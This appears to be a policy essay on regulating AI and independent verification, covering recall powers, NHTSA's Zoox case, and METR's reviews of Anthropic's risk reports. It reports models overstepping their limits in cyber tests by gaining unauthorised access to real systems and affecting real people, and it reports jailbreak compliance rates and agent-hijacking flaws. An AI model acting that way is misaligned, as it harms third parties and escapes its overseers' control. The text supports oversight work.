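Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. The Commission's AI Office can conduct that evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

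The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so little is known about how it will use them. The Act also gives it no way to remove weights that people have already downloaded. It could make a developer stop distributing them, which would slow their spread but not end their use.

The American state laws contain no comparable power. SB 53 allows California to penalise a developer but does not provide for recalling a model. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, but this duty would have covered only the copies they controlled. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models had not become law by mid-September.

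American authorities have occasionally forced a company to destroy a model for other reasons. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models developed using customers' photos, after accusing it of deceiving customers about its use of facial recognition. Such a case depends on unlawful conduct by the company, whereas NHTSA can seek a recall of a dangerous car even if its maker has been honest and careful.

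China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Other countries can use laws that have little to do with AI safety. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of its R1 model remained available to download.

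### Updates that bring new faults

Sceptics reply that updates can introduce new faults as fast as they remove old ones. Waymo's school-bus recall supports them. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected software as starting with the 20 August 2025 release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. The GPT-4o and Grok incidents of 2025 also followed updates.

Suppose each update removes half of a system's serious faults and adds two new ones. However many faults it had at first, the number will settle at about four, because each update will then remove two and add two. More frequent updates would reach that number sooner but would not lower it. To lower it, the developer has to introduce fewer faults or find more of the existing ones before each release.

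Remote updates can also spread a mistake to many machines at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and needed repair by hand.

Companies can reduce these risks by sending an update to a small part of the fleet first, repeating old tests to check that earlier repairs still work, and keeping the previous version ready. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's earlier behaviour quickly because it still had a version that most users had found acceptable. Restoring an earlier version is less useful when it has the dangerous fault that the update was supposed to fix.

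Requiring approval for each change, as Germany does for driverless vehicles, might catch some new faults, but it could leave cars on the road with a known fault while officials review the fix. A better rule would let a company restrict or switch off a dangerous function immediately, but require outside review before the company restores it with new software. Under this rule, Waymo could still have taken its cars off the freeway in May 2026, but it would have needed outside approval to return them in June.

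## Can anyone outside the company check the claim?

Requiring outside approval for a repair helps only if the outsider can tell whether the repair works, and a certificate or safety case helps only if an outsider can check its claims. NHTSA's dispute with Zoox over a robotaxi shows how long such a check can take, even when standards exist and the agency has the power to inspect the vehicle.

### Three years and 64 vehicles

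In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified a driverless vehicle to every applicable federal standard. The vehicle can drive in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals. An exemption was available for such designs, and NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle instead, in the summary that closed its investigation. Public material was enough to raise doubts about the certification, since the brake standard, for example, requires a foot control.

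On 6 September 2022 NHTSA sent Zoox a special order, a binding demand for information about the basis of the certification. Zoox replied on 7 November. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 March 2023 and examined two of the vehicles in person. In December 2024 it gave Zoox an inspection report listing multiple apparent noncompliances. Zoox applied in June 2025 for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. On 4 August NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the audit.

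The dispute lasted three years and concerned 64 vehicles. It began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and NHTSA closed the file three days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

The government caused some of the delay. The programme that Zoox used accepted only foreign vehicles until April 2025, when NHTSA opened it to American ones. Zoox could have applied earlier for a commercial exemption, but those applications were slow too. General Motors applied for a commercial exemption in 2022 for the Origin, Cruise's vehicle without manual controls, and still had no decision when it abandoned the vehicle in 2024.

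Meanwhile, California's DMV relied on the disputed certificate when it allowed Zoox to carry employees in the vehicle on public roads in February 2023. The state's rules required a company to certify that its car met the federal standards or had an exemption, and Zoox had no exemption.

The 2025 exemption required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards. But NHTSA closed the audit without formally deciding whether the certificate had been false, and it announced no penalty. Another company could reasonably conclude that it would lose little by certifying first and applying for an exemption only if NHTSA objected.

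### Permission to do more

Zoox needed a further exemption to run a commercial service. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the application in *Zoox—Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The public file included instructions for rescue crews and Zoox's written answers to the agency's questions, so outsiders could examine some of the evidence before the decision. They could not do so when Zoox certified the vehicle in 2022.

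NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption for two years from 31 July. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility. The agency found that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles and may now deploy up to 5,000.

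The exemption also lets NHTSA control how Zoox uses the vehicles. The agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may expand as the driving software matures. The law firm Baker Donelson explains that NHTSA's new guidance lets a manufacturer start commercial service under an initial authorisation and request changes later. This resembles California's staged permits much more than ordinary self-certification, because a federal official must approve any growth beyond the authorisation.

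NHTSA gained this control only because Zoox's vehicle lacks required equipment, so a company that certifies full compliance avoids it. Axios pointed out that in the same decision NHTSA had acknowledged its limited authority over automated vehicles, and thought this should encourage Tesla to skip the exemption process. NHTSA sent Tesla a special order about the Cybercab's certification in September 2026, four years after it sent one to Zoox.

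### How well NHTSA keeps up

NHTSA has been late in many cases besides Zoox's. Federal auditors found that the agency failed to answer 87.5 percent of petitions within the required time. Of the 35 defect investigations they sampled, 33 had run late. If the auditors chose the sample at random, we can be 95 percent confident that at least four in five of all the agency's investigations were late.

Cars usually stay on the road while a delayed investigation continues, though investigators may still reach the right answer. Some delays come from manufacturers that are slow to hand over data. Outsiders can petition NHTSA for a defect investigation, which lets them raise a danger that the company has not reported. The law gives NHTSA 120 days to grant or deny a petition. For the petition of 23 September 2026 about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones, that period ends on 21 January 2027.

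The agency has corrected some of these problems. In 2023 the Department of Transportation's inspector general credited it with modernising its systems for detecting defects, though it was still missing its targets for finishing investigations. The agency also decides exemption requests much faster than it used to. Zoox waited about two months for its demonstration exemption, and the agency decided on its commercial application less than five months after requesting comments.

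Investigations have not sped up in the same way. The first stage of the inquiry into Tesla's cameras took 17 months, from October 2024 to March 2026. NHTSA's staff also fell by 30 percent, from 790 to 554, after the federal government began cutting jobs in 2025, according to official figures. Faster exemptions mainly help companies, and road users bear most of the harm from slow investigations, so an agency can serve the industry more efficiently without overseeing it any better.

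NHTSA took more than two years from its first questions to produce an inspection report on a vehicle whose missing parts were visible in photographs, even though it had written standards, legal powers and decades of experience. An AI authority that took as long would often be reporting on a model that the developer had already replaced.

### What governments can test

NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and test it without asking the manufacturer. A government laboratory can similarly test an AI model without asking its developer if the model's weights are public. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared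 with 8 percent for the American models tested.

A laboratory can also pay for access to a closed model, but it gets the same version as every other customer. Without the developer's cooperation or a legal right, it cannot switch off the safeguards to see what the underlying model can do, examine an unreleased model, or find out how the developer trained its models.

Cooperation can work well. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

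Cooperation also allowed the UK AI Security Institute to test Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An ordinary customer would have been less likely to discover this, because the public version has those safeguards.

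The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then standard in its cyber tests, but it has since changed the practice. A competent tester must therefore be able to contain a model as well as measure it. Unlike poor isolation at a crash laboratory, which endangers the people inside, a poorly isolated AI test can affect people anywhere.

The European Union's AI Office has the legal right to demand access, which the British and American institutes have lacked. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled the rest of the AI Act, research funding and industrial policy. Its enforcement powers are still new, and it has not yet shown how much of a developer's evidence it can examine for itself.

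### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done much of the most detailed outside checking. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low.

In October 2026 METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their judgement solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not run their own tests of the models. They called their work "relatively lightweight".

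Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. This makes the agreement less reassuring for later models, which will be more capable.

They were much more critical of the argument itself, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

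Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved some of its methodology, but says it changed none of its conclusions. The power to veto still weakens the evidence from published reviews in general, because the public cannot know how many reviews a company has blocked.

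In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that covers the risk of AI automating AI research (METR 2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but relied on evidence from outside the report because the report's own evidence was not enough. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version as a result. Reviewing the argument as well as the conclusion is more useful than a simple pass or fail, because a weak argument that reaches the right conclusion about one model may reach the wrong one about the next.

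### Six evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions, though it can still require some redactions.

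The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators, who saw a private version of the August report and extensive other data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

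Both findings can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement still matters because a threshold is useful only if the company recognises when a model has crossed it. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold since the previous report. An evaluator can tell the public whether a model has crossed the threshold, but someone else has to decide whether it is set at the right level.

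The public could not follow most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

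Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious in this case. Competitors would want details of how a company uses AI to accelerate research, and publishing them might increase the risk that METR was measuring. But because of the redactions, readers must take METR's word about evidence they cannot see, much as they previously had to take Anthropic's. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving the full version in confidence, as NHTSA does with the crash descriptions that Tesla redacts.

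### Should verifiers check claims or look for evidence?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says she would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding ways to test them.

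She also wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Competing developers could then copy safety measures that work, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Publication would also let readers judge the evaluators, because it is hard to tell a careless or overly friendly evaluator from a good one when they publish only a verdict.

This is a fair criticism of attempts to audit a statement such as "our safeguards are adequate", but it applies less to narrow claims about conduct. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of misalignment to check whether a developer ran the promised tests before releasing a model, or whether a named safeguard was switched on. Cotra's kind of investigation is also useful, because its evidence could eventually make developers' broader claims precise enough to audit.

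### Proposals for audits and licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Similarly, SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. An early version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits, which would have made a lenient certifier especially attractive.

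Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice are already expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A developer can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer has made a reasonable effort to find a suitable evaluator and failed. The second exception is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators, but it also lets a developer release a model without independent testing instead of waiting for an evaluator.

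In the United States, outside checking is mostly voluntary. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. METR has shown that one evaluator can examine several competitors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which was legally required to take part.

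*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, calls on Congress to go further and create an independent regulator with powers of inspection. It compares AI with nuclear power and says the United States did not wait for a meltdown before setting up such a body. But part of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, when the same agency both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Congress split the two roles in 1974.

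### Access that the company cannot take away

Every private arrangement described here depends on the developer's continued consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is no real check because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Some banks have government supervisors working inside them, whom the banks cannot remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with these supervisors, but the comparison fails on this point.

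Anthropic would face some public criticism if it ended METR's access, because it has publicly committed to the arrangement and METR could announce that its access had ended. But a company is most likely to want to remove evaluators when they have found something that would delay an important product. A legal duty to provide access, with a penalty for refusing, would put the evaluators in a much stronger position then.

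The company's internal checks may not fill the gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the August risk report. It had not done so when Zvi (2026) examined the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Outside evaluators also need access to more than the finished model. An evaluator who can only prompt it learns little about how the developer trained it or what the developer's own monitoring has missed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read an unredacted draft of the report and could question staff. Their follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover an internal misunderstanding about its training methods, which a test of the model's answers could easily have missed. The misunderstanding might have made the model's written reasoning harder to monitor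 reliably.

### Who pays, and who chooses

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with the state's regulator, which changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned the auditors at these factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements.

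Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it cannot show the effect of each one, but it is good evidence that honest auditing depends heavily on who controls the auditor's income.

The same design could work for AI. Developers would pay a levy, and a public body would appoint the verifiers and pay them from it. American nuclear regulation already works in a similar way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but it chooses the inspectors stationed at each plant and moves them after no more than seven years. The New York bill on outside verification would instead leave each developer to hire its own verifier.

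Repeating the measurement would be harder for AI than for pollution. Two teams can measure the same chimney's emissions with the same instrument, but evaluators may reasonably disagree about what a model's strange behaviour means. The public body could still check whether a verifier had run the tests it reported and whether another team got similar results.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, which removes the most obvious conflict, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

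That criticism deserves weight, but METR's conduct is evidence that it isn't simply a friendly evaluator. It called one of Anthropic's arguments far from adequate while Anthropic could still block the review. The consultancy Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different kind of tie to the company. In December 2025 the two announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

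### Finding people who can do it

Strict independence rules make it harder to find competent evaluators, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or know people who do. Six people also cannot examine everything at a company that trains several models and runs millions of tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

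A licence could require verifiers to prove their skill, for instance by finding faults that the licensing body had planted in a test model. It could also bar them from working for a developer for a year or two after evaluating it. These rules might discourage good candidates unless the work paid well, which is another reason for a levy on developers that can afford it.

A government that licensed private verifiers would still need its own experts to write the examination, compare the verifiers' reports and notice when one is always more lenient than the rest. If the licensing body lost 30 percent of its staff, as NHTSA did, the verifiers might go largely unchecked. But the licensing body would probably need fewer specialists than an agency that evaluated every model itself.

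### The objection that outsiders know less

A developer's staff designed the model's training, have used the model for months, and can look up almost anything about it. They may reasonably think that an outside evaluator will miss real dangers and raise false alarms. If regulators gave too much weight to a poorly informed evaluator, they could delay a safe model or, worse, approve a dangerous one.

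Outsiders know less than the companies do, and Cotra thinks this makes it hard for outside scientists to contribute to discussions of standards. But someone can check a claim without knowing as much as the person who made it. NHTSA could not have designed Zoox's robotaxi, yet it found apparent violations by inspecting two of the vehicles. An outsider also has different incentives, since it does not earn more if the product is released sooner.

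Being checked can also make a company look harder at its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

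Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

An outsider could not have matched this search by reading a sample. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, an evaluator who read a million random transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the four (4 × 1/481). Evaluators therefore need to use the company's search tools and confirm that the search covers all the records. Even the company's staff, who knew their own systems far better than METR did, had searched the wrong set of files.

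More access will not settle every disagreement. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw in October had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. When the developer's own experts are this unsure what the evidence means, their greater knowledge is a weak reason to let the developer alone decide whether to go ahead.
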